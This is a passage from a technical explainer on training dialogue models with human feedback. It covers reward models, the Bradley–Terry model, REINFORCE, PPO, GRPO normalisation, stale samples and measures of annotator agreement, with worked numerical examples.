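Still, the format seems to affect what people pay attention to. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, annotators rated the more detailed reply higher but chose the more accurate one when they saw the two together. The format also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues fit one reward model to GPT-3.5's ratings and another to its pairwise choices, then used each to pick the best of several replies. When people compared the results in pairs, the system based on pairs beat the original model's win rate by 11.2 points and the one based on ratings beat it by 5.3. When people rated the results instead, the system based on pairs led by 4 points and the one based on ratings by 5. A developer who changes the format between rounds may therefore see an improvement, or miss one, for reasons unrelated to the policy.

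### Scoring during the chat or afterwards

Nie and colleagues collect judgements in two settings. In *static annotation*, an annotator reads an existing conversation and judges alternative final replies. In *interactive annotation*, the annotator chats with the character and judges its replies after every turn. In some of these chats, the team asks annotators to challenge the character mildly, mark any reply that contradicts the character's description, and write a replacement if both candidate replies do.

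Static annotation lets the team use real users' conversations and give the same replies to several annotators, which it needs to measure agreement. But the annotator has to infer what the user wanted, whereas in a live chat she knows because she is the user. Her choice of reply in a live chat can also affect every later turn, so when the team compares two models this way, it continues each conversation with a reply from a randomly chosen model, whichever one she preferred.

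Live judgements were harder to predict. The team's newest reward model agreed with 74.2% of annotators' choices in the latest static batch and 66.9% in the latest interactive one, where guessing would score 50%. Earlier reward models managed only 50% to 55% on interactive batches that were not in their training data. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the changing nature of live conversation. Annotators in a live chat may also judge replies partly by aims they never type, which no reward model could recover from the text.

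### Scoring one reply or a whole conversation

In both of Nie and colleagues' settings, each reply is judged on its own, which can penalise replies whose value appears later. Suppose the model had asked Ines, "Is there anything your landlord might take badly?" The question would look unhelpful beside a finished draft. But Ines might have replied that he hates being pressed for dates, and the next draft would then have been better than any of the four.

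Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, made this case for comparing whole conversations. In their method, two conversations start from the same context and run to the end, and a judge picks the better one. For each reply, the algorithm then estimates how likely the finished conversation is to win such a comparison. A clarifying question can therefore receive a high value without anyone judging it in isolation.

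They tested the method on a small language model that tutored a simulated student, and it clearly outperformed training on single turns. The researchers generated the conversations with Google's Gemini model, and an automatic judge, not a human teacher, assessed them against a written standard for effective teaching. Human judging would cost much more, since someone would have to read two full conversations to produce one preference. Judging a ten-turn conversation turn by turn yields ten preferences and shows which replies were at fault, whereas the algorithm needs many examples to identify those replies from judgments of whole conversations.

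### From preferences to a reward: the Bradley–Terry model

A policy-gradient update needs a number for each reply, but a preference pair supplies only an order. Most reward models bridge the gap with a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It rests on an assumption about odds. The odds of a over b are the probability that a teacher prefers a, divided by the probability that she prefers b. Bradley and Terry's model assumes that odds multiply:

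odds(a over c) = odds(a over b) × odds(b over c)

If teachers prefer A to C by 3 to 1 and C to D by 2 to 1, they must prefer A to D by 6 to 1.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Choose any reply to the prompt as a reference point and let r(a) be the logarithm of the odds of a over that reference. It follows that

log odds(a over b) = r(a) − r(b)

If P is the probability that the teacher prefers a, the odds are P / (1 − P). Substituting this and solving for P gives

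P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ, the logistic function, converts any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

To fit the reward model, the developer starts with a language model, adds an output that produces a single number, and trains it to make the teachers' actual choices probable. For a prompt x with a chosen reply y_c and a rejected reply y_r, the loss is

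−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen reply's reward is 1 higher than the rejected reply's, 0.69 if the two are equal and 1.31 if the chosen reply's is 1 lower. Training raises the chosen reply's reward and lowers the rejected one's, and the adjustment is almost three times as strong when the chosen reply's reward is 1 lower as when it is 1 higher. Flipped labels pull the fitted reward gaps towards zero. The formula does not cover ties, so Bansal and colleagues discarded them, while Zhao and colleagues used an extended version that includes them.

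Now add a constant c(x) to the reward of every reply to prompt x. The gap becomes

(r(x, y_c) + c(x)) − (r(x, y_r) + c(x)) = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)

and neither the predictions nor the loss change. Nothing in the data determines c(x), and it can be different for every prompt. If reply A gets a reward of 2 and an answer to someone else's question about pasta gets 4, this does not show that the pasta answer is better. Stiennon and colleagues' convention for setting the zero doesn't remove the difference, because it shifts all prompts by the same amount.

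Subtracting the mean reward for each prompt removes c(x) from advantages calculated within that prompt, but c(x) still affects comparisons with a fixed threshold. Nie and colleagues use such a threshold to build fine-tuning examples. They sample several replies to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward only if that reward exceeds a set value. This rule can reject a good reply because c(x) is low for its prompt.

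Zhao and colleagues suggest a possible remedy. They used paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on as *anchors* to place the comparison results on a common five-point scale. A dialogue developer could similarly ask teachers to rate a few replies to each prompt, but the method remains untested for dialogue.

Even a common scale would not fully capture how much a mistake matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting a spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version in each case, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns similar gaps to both. The paper proves that no algorithm using only such preferences can always find the model a developer would most prefer, because they do not show how to trade an improvement on one prompt against a loss on another.

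They propose asking how much a teacher would pay to replace one reply with the other. They collected these values for more than 25,000 pairs, and labellers reported that this added roughly 6% to 10% to the time per judgement. A model trained on the payments predicted unseen payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. The evidence for the remedy is still weaker than the theoretical objection, because the test favoured the model trained to predict payments and the payments were hypothetical.

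### Why developers replace the teacher with a model

Direct scoring avoids all the assumptions in the Bradley–Terry model, but the scoring time adds up quickly. At one minute a reply, an update with 1,000 prompts and eight replies to each takes about 133 hours to score. That is more than three weeks of full-time work for one person, or 400 hours in total if three teachers score every reply. After the update, the policy produces new replies and the scoring starts again. At the same speed, scoring just one reply to each of the half a million prompts that Bai and colleagues used would take about 8,400 hours.

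A reward model also requires a lot of human labour. Stiennon and colleagues' dataset contains 64,832 comparisons, and collecting the training data took thousands of hours of labellers' time. The same number of direct scores would have been enough to rate eight replies to each of about 8,100 prompts once. A reward model trained on the comparisons can score any number of replies, including those from policies that did not exist when the labellers were working. Training also no longer has to pause for human scores between policy updates.

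On typical examples, a reward model can agree with a person nearly as often as another person does. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time on news articles, which it had not been trained on, while the labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. When the researchers swapped people's roles in summaries, the model gave the altered version the lower score 97.2% of the time, so it was responding to more than style.

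A reward model's mistakes differ from a teacher's. Labellers edited some summaries to improve them, and when the edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A tired teacher's random errors tend to cancel over many replies, but a reward model's bias toward longer replies affects every score, so sampling more replies only gives the policy more opportunities to learn that bias. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

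Nie and colleagues check their main reward model against a second one. The main model scores each reply separately, and the policy trains on those scores. The second compares two replies and predicts which one an annotator would prefer. The team uses both when deciding whether a new version is better than the last. The second model can expose mistakes specific to the first, but both learn from the same annotators' preferences, so both can reproduce any bias in those preferences.

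## The policy update and how scoring errors enter it

A policy-gradient update treats a reward the same way whether it comes from a teacher or a reward model. It raises or lowers the probability of each sampled reply in proportion to the reward, so an error in the reward becomes an error in that adjustment. Whether these errors cancel over many replies depends on the kind of error and how the software rescales the scores.

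### The basic policy gradient

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the policy gives reply y to prompt x, and let r(y) be the reward for that reply. The average reward for the prompt is

J = Σ π(y | x) r(y)

where the sum runs over every possible reply. To raise J, the software needs its gradient, ∇J, a list of numbers showing how J responds to a small change in each of the model's parameters. The rewards do not depend on the parameters, so

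∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y | x)

There are far too many possible replies to add up. But the gradient of a logarithm, ∇log π, equals ∇π / π, so ∇π can be replaced with π ∇log π:

∇J = Σ π(y | x) r(y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y | x)]

The gradient of the expected reward is an average over replies that the policy produces, so the software can estimate it by sampling a few replies, getting a reward r for each, and averaging r ∇log π. Ronald Williams published this method, REINFORCE, in 1992. It suits human scoring because it needs only the score, not a formula for how the teacher arrived at it.

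For a language model, log π is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in the reply, so every token gets the same reward. When a teacher marks reply D down for leaving out how long the boiler has been broken, the update also discourages D's polite opening. Only many other replies with polite openings and better scores can correct that.

Ines's four scores, 6, 2, 5 and 3, are all positive, so plain REINFORCE pushes up all four replies, including the threat to withhold rent. It still works on average, because probabilities must add up to 1 and the larger push for A comes partly at B's expense. With only a few samples, though, the estimate is erratic. Subtracting a baseline b from every reward makes it steadier and does not change its average, because

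E[b ∇log π(y | x)] = b Σ ∇π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

With a baseline of 4, the rewards become the advantages +2, −2, +1 and −1.

This proof requires a baseline that does not depend on the reply. The mean score of the sampled replies depends on it slightly, because it includes the reply's own score. This multiplies the average gradient by (G − 1)/G for a group of G replies, which is three quarters for a group of four, but does not change its direction.

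### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the score is r = m + e, where m is the reply's true score and e is an error. The average gradient splits into two parts:

E[m ∇log π] + E[e ∇log π]

The second part is zero if the error averages zero for every reply. It is also zero if every reply has the same average error, because a constant error, such as a teacher's uniform harshness, acts like a baseline.

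To see the cost of random error, suppose the policy can give Ines only replies A and C, with true scores of 6 and 5. If p is the probability of A, the gradient with respect to the log odds of A is

p(1 − p)(r_A − r_C)

At p = 0.5, the gradient is 0.25, in favour of A. If the scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point, the average gradient is still 0.25, but an update based on one scored reply, with a baseline of 5.5, goes in the wrong direction 31% of the time. With 16 scored replies, that falls to about 2%.

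Systematic error, by contrast, can reverse the direction of the update. If teachers add 1.5 points to long replies, C averages 6.5 and the gradient becomes −0.125, which favours C. Collecting more scores makes the update more consistent but doesn't correct its direction. Errors that depend on the reply don't always cause a reversal, however. In Li and colleagues' simulation, randomly withholding rewards halved the gap between right and wrong answers, but right answers still earned more reward on average.

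Random variation can do considerable harm in practice. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn to recommend films from Reddit threads. The standard method rewards a list of films for matching the suggestions of one randomly chosen person who replied to the thread. On the main dataset, the choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. In 55% of comparisons between lists, every list got the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those comparisons.

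With a fixed scale for the advantages, averaging the reward over everyone who replied, instead of using one person's reply, reduces the variance of the update without changing its expected value. Li, Jiang and colleagues proved this, and in their experiments averaging raised the share of people's suggestions that the model recovered by 1.4 percentage points. Their final method counts a film as correct if anyone suggested it. It needed only 25% to 53% as many steps to match the score that the standard method reached after 2,000, but the gap was often small when they trained both until neither improved. Random variation therefore seems mostly to have slowed training, though counting every suggestion equally also changes what the model learns. The rewards came from matching film titles, so this is indirect evidence about people who score replies.

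### Clipping and the KL penalty

Scored replies are expensive, so developers often take several gradient steps on the same batch. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits how far those steps can go. It compares the reply's probability now with its probability when the software sampled it:

ρ = π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

It then maximises the smaller of

ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A

where A is the advantage and clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, the update stops pushing a good reply up once it is 20% more probable than before, and stops pushing a bad one down once it is 20% less probable. If a good reply has become less probable by accident, the limit does not apply and the update can still push it back up. For language models, the software usually applies the rule to each token separately.

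Clipping limits the effect of one batch of scores, but small steps in the same wrong direction can still add up over many batches. The KL penalty limits the total distance by subtracting

β Σ π(y | x) log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

from the objective. Here π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical. If the reference model chooses A and C equally often, a policy that chooses A 80% of the time has a divergence of 0.19, and one that chooses A 99% of the time has a divergence of 0.64.

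The policy that maximises the average reward minus this penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) e^(r(y)/β)

With true scores of 6 for A and 5 for C, the best policy chooses A 73% of the time when β is 1 and almost always when β is 0.1. If teachers' preference for length raises C's score to 6.5, the policy chooses A 38% of the time when β is 1 and 0.7% of the time when β is 0.1. A strong penalty therefore limits the damage from a biased reward, including damage from over-optimising a learned reward, but it also limits what the policy learns from accurate scores.

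Nie and colleagues use a moving average of the initial model and later checkpoints as the reference model. Because this reference follows the policy, it slows the policy's movement without tying it permanently to the initial model.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

PPO normally uses a *critic*, a separate network that predicts the reward for a prompt, as its baseline. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training on mathematics, does without one. It samples a group of replies to the same prompt and calculates

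A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

It then uses A in the clipped objective, usually with a KL penalty. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, as in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026). Some software divides by G − 1 instead of G when averaging, which makes the advantages somewhat smaller.

Dividing by the standard deviation puts all prompts on the same scale, so a cautious teacher who only gives scores between 4 and 6 has as much influence as one who uses the full range. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) adds that the division lowers the variance of the gradient and makes training more stable. But the division causes problems when the differences between scores are mostly error.

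The table shows three groups of four replies scored out of 10. In the first, the replies really differ in quality. In the other two, all four are equally good.

| Group | Scores | Score minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real differences | 2, 4, 6, 8 | −3, −1, +1, +3 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| Equal replies, one slip by the teacher | 6, 6, 6, 7 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.75 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
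| Equal replies, two from a mild teacher and two from a harsh one | 6, 6, 4, 4 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

The reply that gained a point by accident is reinforced more strongly than the reply that was truly the best of its group. The size of the error makes no difference, since scores of 6, 6, 6 and 6.1 also give the highest-scoring reply an advantage of 1.73. In general, if one reply in a group of G gets a higher score and all the others tie, its advantage is the square root of G − 1, or 2.65 in a group of eight. However, a larger group spreads its total influence over more replies.

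Li, Jiang and colleagues describe a case in which only one of 40 people suggested a film. When they averaged the reward over all 40 and divided by the group's standard deviation, a single list containing that film could get the same advantage as if all 40 had suggested it. In one run with this reward, the divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Training was stable in another run with a different model and a control on list length, so such instability is a risk but not inevitable.

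The division also weakens the earlier claim about random error, which relies on the errors averaging out because they are added to the score. In GRPO, the same errors also affect the standard deviation that the software divides by, and the average of a ratio generally doesn't equal the ratio of the averages.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two replies, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores leaves only the order of the scores, so the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the scores tie. Without errors, a pair of replies worth 6 and 5 therefore has the same influence as a pair worth 6 and 3. If the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point, the better reply's average advantage falls to 0.52 for the first pair and 0.97 for the second, so the average update depends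 on how noisy the teachers' scores are.

The average update can even change direction when teachers disagree more about some replies than others. Suppose 60% of teachers give A a 4 and 40% give it a 9, for an average of 6, while everyone gives C a 5. If one randomly chosen teacher scores both replies, A's score minus the group mean is −0.5 with 60% probability and +2 with 40%, which averages +0.5, so the basic gradient favours A. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns those values into −1 and +1. A's average advantage is then −0.2, so GRPO favours C.

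*SocialRL* (2026), which trains models for social conversation, shows that the error from estimating the standard deviation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/G, where G is the group size, provided the rewards really vary. But for prompts whose rewards vary little, *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies the noise in the gradient, and the noise grows as the rewards get closer together.

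Experiments on dropping or changing the division by the standard deviation have given mixed results, which seem to depend on the type of reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with a learned reward. Dropping the division raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, from 48.7% to 52.6%, as judged by GPT-4o. On mathematics, with exact right-or-wrong rewards, dropping it made little difference. Li, Jiang and colleagues, who also used right-or-wrong rewards, compared dividing by each group's standard deviation with dividing by the whole batch's. Using the group's improved their smallest model's result by 0.7 points and made no clear difference to larger models. Teachers' scores on a scale are more like the learned reward, because they contain both small real differences and errors of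 a similar size.

### Who should score a group, and what to do with near-ties

One teacher should score all the replies in a group, because that teacher's harshness then cancels. If the developer can afford two teachers, both should score every reply, and the developer should subtract each teacher's mean from that teacher's scores before averaging the two. Splitting a group between teachers is the worst arrangement, and dropping the standard deviation does not fix it, as the last row of the table shows. Splitting does the most harm if the software sorts the replies by length and sends the first two to the mild teacher, because the update will then systematically favour short or long replies.

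When a split is unavoidable, the developer can compare each score with the teacher's own past average. If the mild teacher usually gives a 6 and the harsh one a 4, all four advantages in the last group become zero. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of correction to groups of users with different tastes, using automatic rewards. On a film-prediction task, the correction raised accuracy from 63.8% to 65.8%. To use it for teachers, the developer would need enough past scores from each one, on replies of similar average quality. Otherwise, a teacher who happened to see worse replies would look harsh.

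To handle near-ties, the developer needs to know how much one teacher's scores vary when the replies are equally good. If her errors have a standard deviation of one point, her scores for four equally good replies will have a variance of 0.75 on average. The group with one slip has a variance of only 0.19, so the developer has no good reason to update on its scores. The group with real differences has a variance of 5, far more than error alone would usually produce. A rule that discards only exact ties would keep both groups.

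The developer could skip groups whose scores vary too little, ask for more scores, or change the scale of the advantages. GRPO software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Raising that constant to 1 would reduce the lucky reply's advantage from 1.73 to 0.52, but would reduce the truly best reply's advantage only from 1.34 to 0.93. The developer could also use one standard deviation for the whole batch, as *C-GRPO* (2026) does to handle groups of different sizes. If the batch contained only these two groups, the lucky reply's advantage would be 0.47 and the best reply's would be 1.86.

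Nie and colleagues prefer prompts with a high variance in reward, which would also remove many near-ties. But with human scores, the same rule could favour groups scored partly by a mild teacher and partly by a harsh one, because the teachers' disagreement looks like a difference in quality.

### Scores that arrive late

Teachers may take days to score a batch of replies. If the developer pauses training until they finish, the first gradient step uses replies from the current policy and needs no correction. If training continues on other prompts, the replies become *stale*, meaning they reflect what an older policy tended to write.

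Suppose the old policy chose A 80% of the time and C 20%, and the current policy chooses each 50% of the time. A batch of 100 stale replies contains about 80 As and 20 Cs. To correct the mix, the software multiplies each reply's contribution by an *importance ratio*, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. The ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for C, so the As and the Cs each have a total weight of about 50.

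With this correction, an error in the score of one C counts four times as much as an error in the score of one A, and the weighted batch is only about as informative as 64 fresh replies. Replies that the old policy never wrote still have no scores, and the ratio does not correct for outdated conversation histories or changes in teachers' standards.

Long replies make the ratio unstable. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1% more probable, the whole reply becomes 7.3 times as probable. PPO and GRPO usually avoid such extremes by computing a separate ratio for each token and clipping it. The correction is only approximate, because each token's ratio ignores changes in the probability of the earlier tokens.

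Nie and colleagues use an additional ratio in their version of GRPO to correct for a mismatch between two copies of the model. One copy generates replies and the other is trained, and the two may assign slightly different probabilities to the same text.

### Li and colleagues' early experiments

In 2016, Li and colleagues tested how well a bot could learn, both immediately and in large batches, from feedback on its own answers. Their simulator drew questions from two existing datasets, one with 1,000 short stories about people moving between rooms and the other with about 100,000 questions about films. A scripted teacher asked a question, the bot chose an answer, and the teacher responded with words, a reward, or both. In the main task, the teacher confirmed every correct answer in words but rewarded only half of them, and gave the right answer whenever the bot was wrong.

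The researchers compared three ways to learn from this:

- *Reward-based imitation* trains the bot to repeat the answers that earned a reward and ignores the rest.
- REINFORCE also uses the unrewarded answers, with a baseline that a small regression model predicts.
- *Forward prediction* does not use rewards. The bot learns to predict what the teacher will say about its answer, which indirectly teaches it which answers are right.

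With frequent updates, REINFORCE did about as well as reward-based imitation at its best setting. The imitation method could get stuck on a few answers unless the bot sometimes chose at random, whereas REINFORCE explores by sampling from the policy. The number of answers collected between updates made little difference, so Li and colleagues saw no need for importance ratios. This suggests that stale samples did little harm in their experiments, but their bot picked answers from a list and the scripted teacher's standard never changed.

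Because large batches are more practical with real people, Li and colleagues also tried collecting a full dataset's worth of answers, training until the bot stopped improving, and starting again. The table shows accuracy on the stories after each round.

| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based imitation | 74% | 87% | 90% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| Forward prediction | 99% | 96% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 29% |
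| Forward prediction with balanced data | 99% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Forward prediction with 50% random answers | 98% | 98% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 99% |

By the third round of training with forward prediction, the bot made so few mistakes that the teacher almost always responded positively. The bot therefore learned to predict a positive response whatever the question was, and its accuracy fell. Its new mistakes made the dataset more varied, its accuracy recovered, and the cycle repeated.

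Balancing the data so that each type of teacher response appeared equally often prevented the collapse. Having the bot answer at random half of the time also prevented it, but with random answers only 25% of the time, accuracy still fell to 26% in the fourth round. Combining forward prediction with reward-based imitation also kept accuracy at 94% or higher. The instability came from forward prediction, so it is not evidence that REINFORCE is unstable. Policy-gradient methods have a milder version of the problem, because a policy that almost always gets good scores produces many groups in which the scores don't differ, and it can't learn from those groups.

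In the test with real people, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote questions about films and commented on the bot's answers. The researchers first trained the bot on 1,000 questions with known answers, then used comments on its answers to another 10,000. Reward-based imitation reached 37.5% accuracy when every correct answer earned a reward, and forward prediction reached 35.8% from the comments alone. Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 44.1%, so the comments added information that the rewards lacked.

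This part of the study showed that people's comments can help train a dialogue model. It did not test how errors in people's scores affect a policy gradient, because it did not use REINFORCE, the workers could see the correct answer when they wrote their comments, and the researchers supplied the rewards.

### GRPO compared with online DPO

DPO skips the advantage and trains directly on preference pairs. For a preferred reply y_c and a rejected reply y_r, it minimises

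−log σ(β log[π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log[π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)])

where σ is the logistic function. This makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, while the comparison with the reference model plays the role of the KL penalty. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. In *online DPO*, the current policy generates new replies during training, and a judge or reward model decides which is better.

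Nie and colleagues started with online DPO and later switched to GRPO. They trained two models from the same checkpoint and data, one with each method, and compared them in a randomised test on live users. Engagement breadth was 1.52% higher with the GRPO model. They do not report a margin of error or the effect on engagement depth for this comparison, so the result is modest evidence for GRPO.

They suggest that GRPO did better because it uses the scores of all the sampled replies. With Ines's replies, a pair of A and B teaches the policy to prefer a friendly message to a threat. From the same group, GRPO can also learn that C is good but not as good as A, and that D is worse than both. Online DPO would also have the problem with near-ties. If a slip gives one of two equal replies a 7 and the other a 6, the preference pair looks the same as one with a real difference.

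The choice of algorithm may also matter less than the data. Switching to near-policy prompts raised engagement breadth about as much as changing the algorithm did, and it also greatly increased depth. Nie and colleagues conclude that other design decisions can have more influence than the exact update formula.

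## How consistent human teachers are

Suppose two teachers read Ines's replies, and one ranks A first while the other ranks C first. One of them may have misread a reply, or they may want different things from a letter to a landlord. Collecting more scores will correct occasional misreadings but won't remove a lasting difference in taste. Studies of human feedback usually report disagreement as a single figure, which combines both causes.

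### What the agreement statistics measure

*Percentage agreement* is the share of items on which two teachers give the same judgement. It is easy to understand, but some of the agreement happens by chance. Two teachers who tossed coins to choose between two options would agree half the time on average.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for luck when two teachers sort items into categories. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each teacher uses each label, then

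κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

If two teachers agree on 73% of pairs of replies and each picks the first reply half of the time, their chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.46, which means their agreement is a little less than halfway from chance to perfect.

The same 73% implies an accuracy if every pair has a right answer and each teacher finds it with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

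p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

which gives a p of about 0.84. If both teachers have a weakness for long replies, they will make some of the same mistakes, and their true accuracy could be lower.

Other situations can also produce 73% agreement. For example, 84% of teachers might always prefer a friendly message and 16% a firm one, with nobody making mistakes. Or all teachers might agree on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Giving one teacher the same pairs again helps distinguish these explanations. She will repeat every choice if the disagreement comes from taste, but only 73% of them if it comes from independent mistakes or random choices.

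*Test-retest consistency*, the usual measure of intra-rater consistency, is how often a teacher makes the same judgement when shown the same replies again. A high score doesn't show that the judgements are right, since a teacher who always picks the longer reply will score 100%. The score will be too high if a teacher remembers her first answers, and it will fall if she has learned something in the meantime.

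Kappa can be misleading when one label dominates. If two teachers check 100 replies for threats and each flags two, with no overlap, they agree on 96% of the replies but their kappa is slightly below zero. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that remember users' preferences, two annotators checked whether 400 preferences were still valid, and both said yes every time. Their agreement was 100%, but kappa was undefined because chance agreement was also 100%. These results don't show whether the annotators would have recognised an invalid preference.

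*Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number of teachers, with missing scores, and with scales on which a near miss should count for less than a wide one. It is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if the scores were shuffled among the items. Alpha depends heavily on how much the items differ. Suppose two teachers give scores one point apart on half of the replies and identical scores on the rest. With squared differences, alpha is about 0.94 if their scores spread evenly from 1 to 7, but about 0 if every score is a 5 or a 6. A developer whose policy has stopped producing bad replies could therefore see alpha collapse although the teachers are as careful as before.

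Ties can matter more than the choice of statistic. When people compared research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), they gave the same verdict 44.0% of the time and opposite verdicts 10.0% of the time. In most of their disagreements, one person saw a tie and the other did not. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics, James (2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals and looking at the pattern of disagreement as well as its size.

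### Agreement rates in published systems

The best-known figures for language models date from 2020 to 2022. They are now mostly of historical interest, and they compare different groups of people. Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on summaries. In 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, reported agreement on replies to a wide range of requests, and Bai and colleagues reported it for open-ended chat. The last column gives the kappa that each agreement rate implies if chance agreement is 50%.

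| Source | Whose judgements | Agreement | Implied kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers and researchers | 77% ± 2% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with one another | 73% ± 4% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers who supplied the training data, with one another | 72.6% ± 1.5% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers who supplied none, with one another | 77.3% ± 1.3% | 0.55 |
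| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers | About 63% | 0.26 |

Agreement between labellers and researchers shows how well the labellers have learned the researchers' standard. After labellers in an earlier project by some of the same people approved of summaries that the researchers thought were poor, Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and sent them regular feedback. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, which probably partly explains their lower agreement.

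In recent studies, agreement between annotators varied greatly with the question. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators decided whether a reply broke one specific rule and agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments and agreed only 56.0% of the time, with an alpha of 0.118. Agreement can vary even when the same people answer both questions. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judged replies to people in distress, with a kappa of 0.80 on whether a reply soothed the person but 0.40 on whether it endorsed the person's view.

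Different people's scores can also correlate almost perfectly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the average correlation between nine people who rated language models' replies was 0.967. But correlation ignores harshness, so a teacher who always scores two points below her colleague still correlates perfectly with her. The paper's other figure, 0.996, accounts for harshness, but it measures the reliability of the nine people's average score, not of one person's.

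### The same teacher, twice

Few studies give a teacher the same item twice. The one closest to the training loop is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one of the replies drew on memories of that person. Like Ines, the participants were judging replies to things they had really asked.

Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

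Some of the other 24 comparisons may not have been reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same". The sample is also small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Even at 79%, about one preference in five would not last three days, even though the researchers had chosen pairs with substantial differences. Because of this inconsistency, they tested their reward model only on the stronger preferences.

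If this result holds more widely, stable differences in taste cannot explain all the disagreement between teachers. The participants failed to repeat their own preference in 32% of comparisons, while Ouyang and colleagues' labellers disagreed with one another in 23% to 27%. The tasks were different, so these rates are only loosely comparable.

Two studies outside dialogue measured how consistent people were with themselves and with each other on the same material. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two replies were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again much later, with the replies in the opposite order, every rating was within one point of the original. Alpha between different people was only 0.606 for similarity of form and 0.329 for similarity of meaning. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), where people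 identified techniques of social influence, alpha averaged 0.442 between a person's first and second attempts and about 0.32 between people. Both results suggest that part of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people.

A changed answer can also be an improvement, and *How Annotation Trains Annotators* points out that perfect self-agreement would rule out learning. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts, and their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than either annotator's did with her own first scores. They may have needed the first pass to work out what the scale meant.

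Teachers can also vary from day to day. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled sentences from research papers, including whether the style was annoying, and labelled 80 of them a second time without being warned. One gave the same label to 61 of the 80 and the other to 67. The second annotator called 5.6% of the sentences from recent papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. Her rate stayed flat within each batch. A shift like that would cancel out of the advantages if she scored all the replies to a prompt in one sitting, but not if she split them between the two days.

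### Large gaps between similar items

Most datasets of human feedback contain no planned repeats, so Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two of them for near-repeats. In PRISM, people from many countries chatted with language models and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100.

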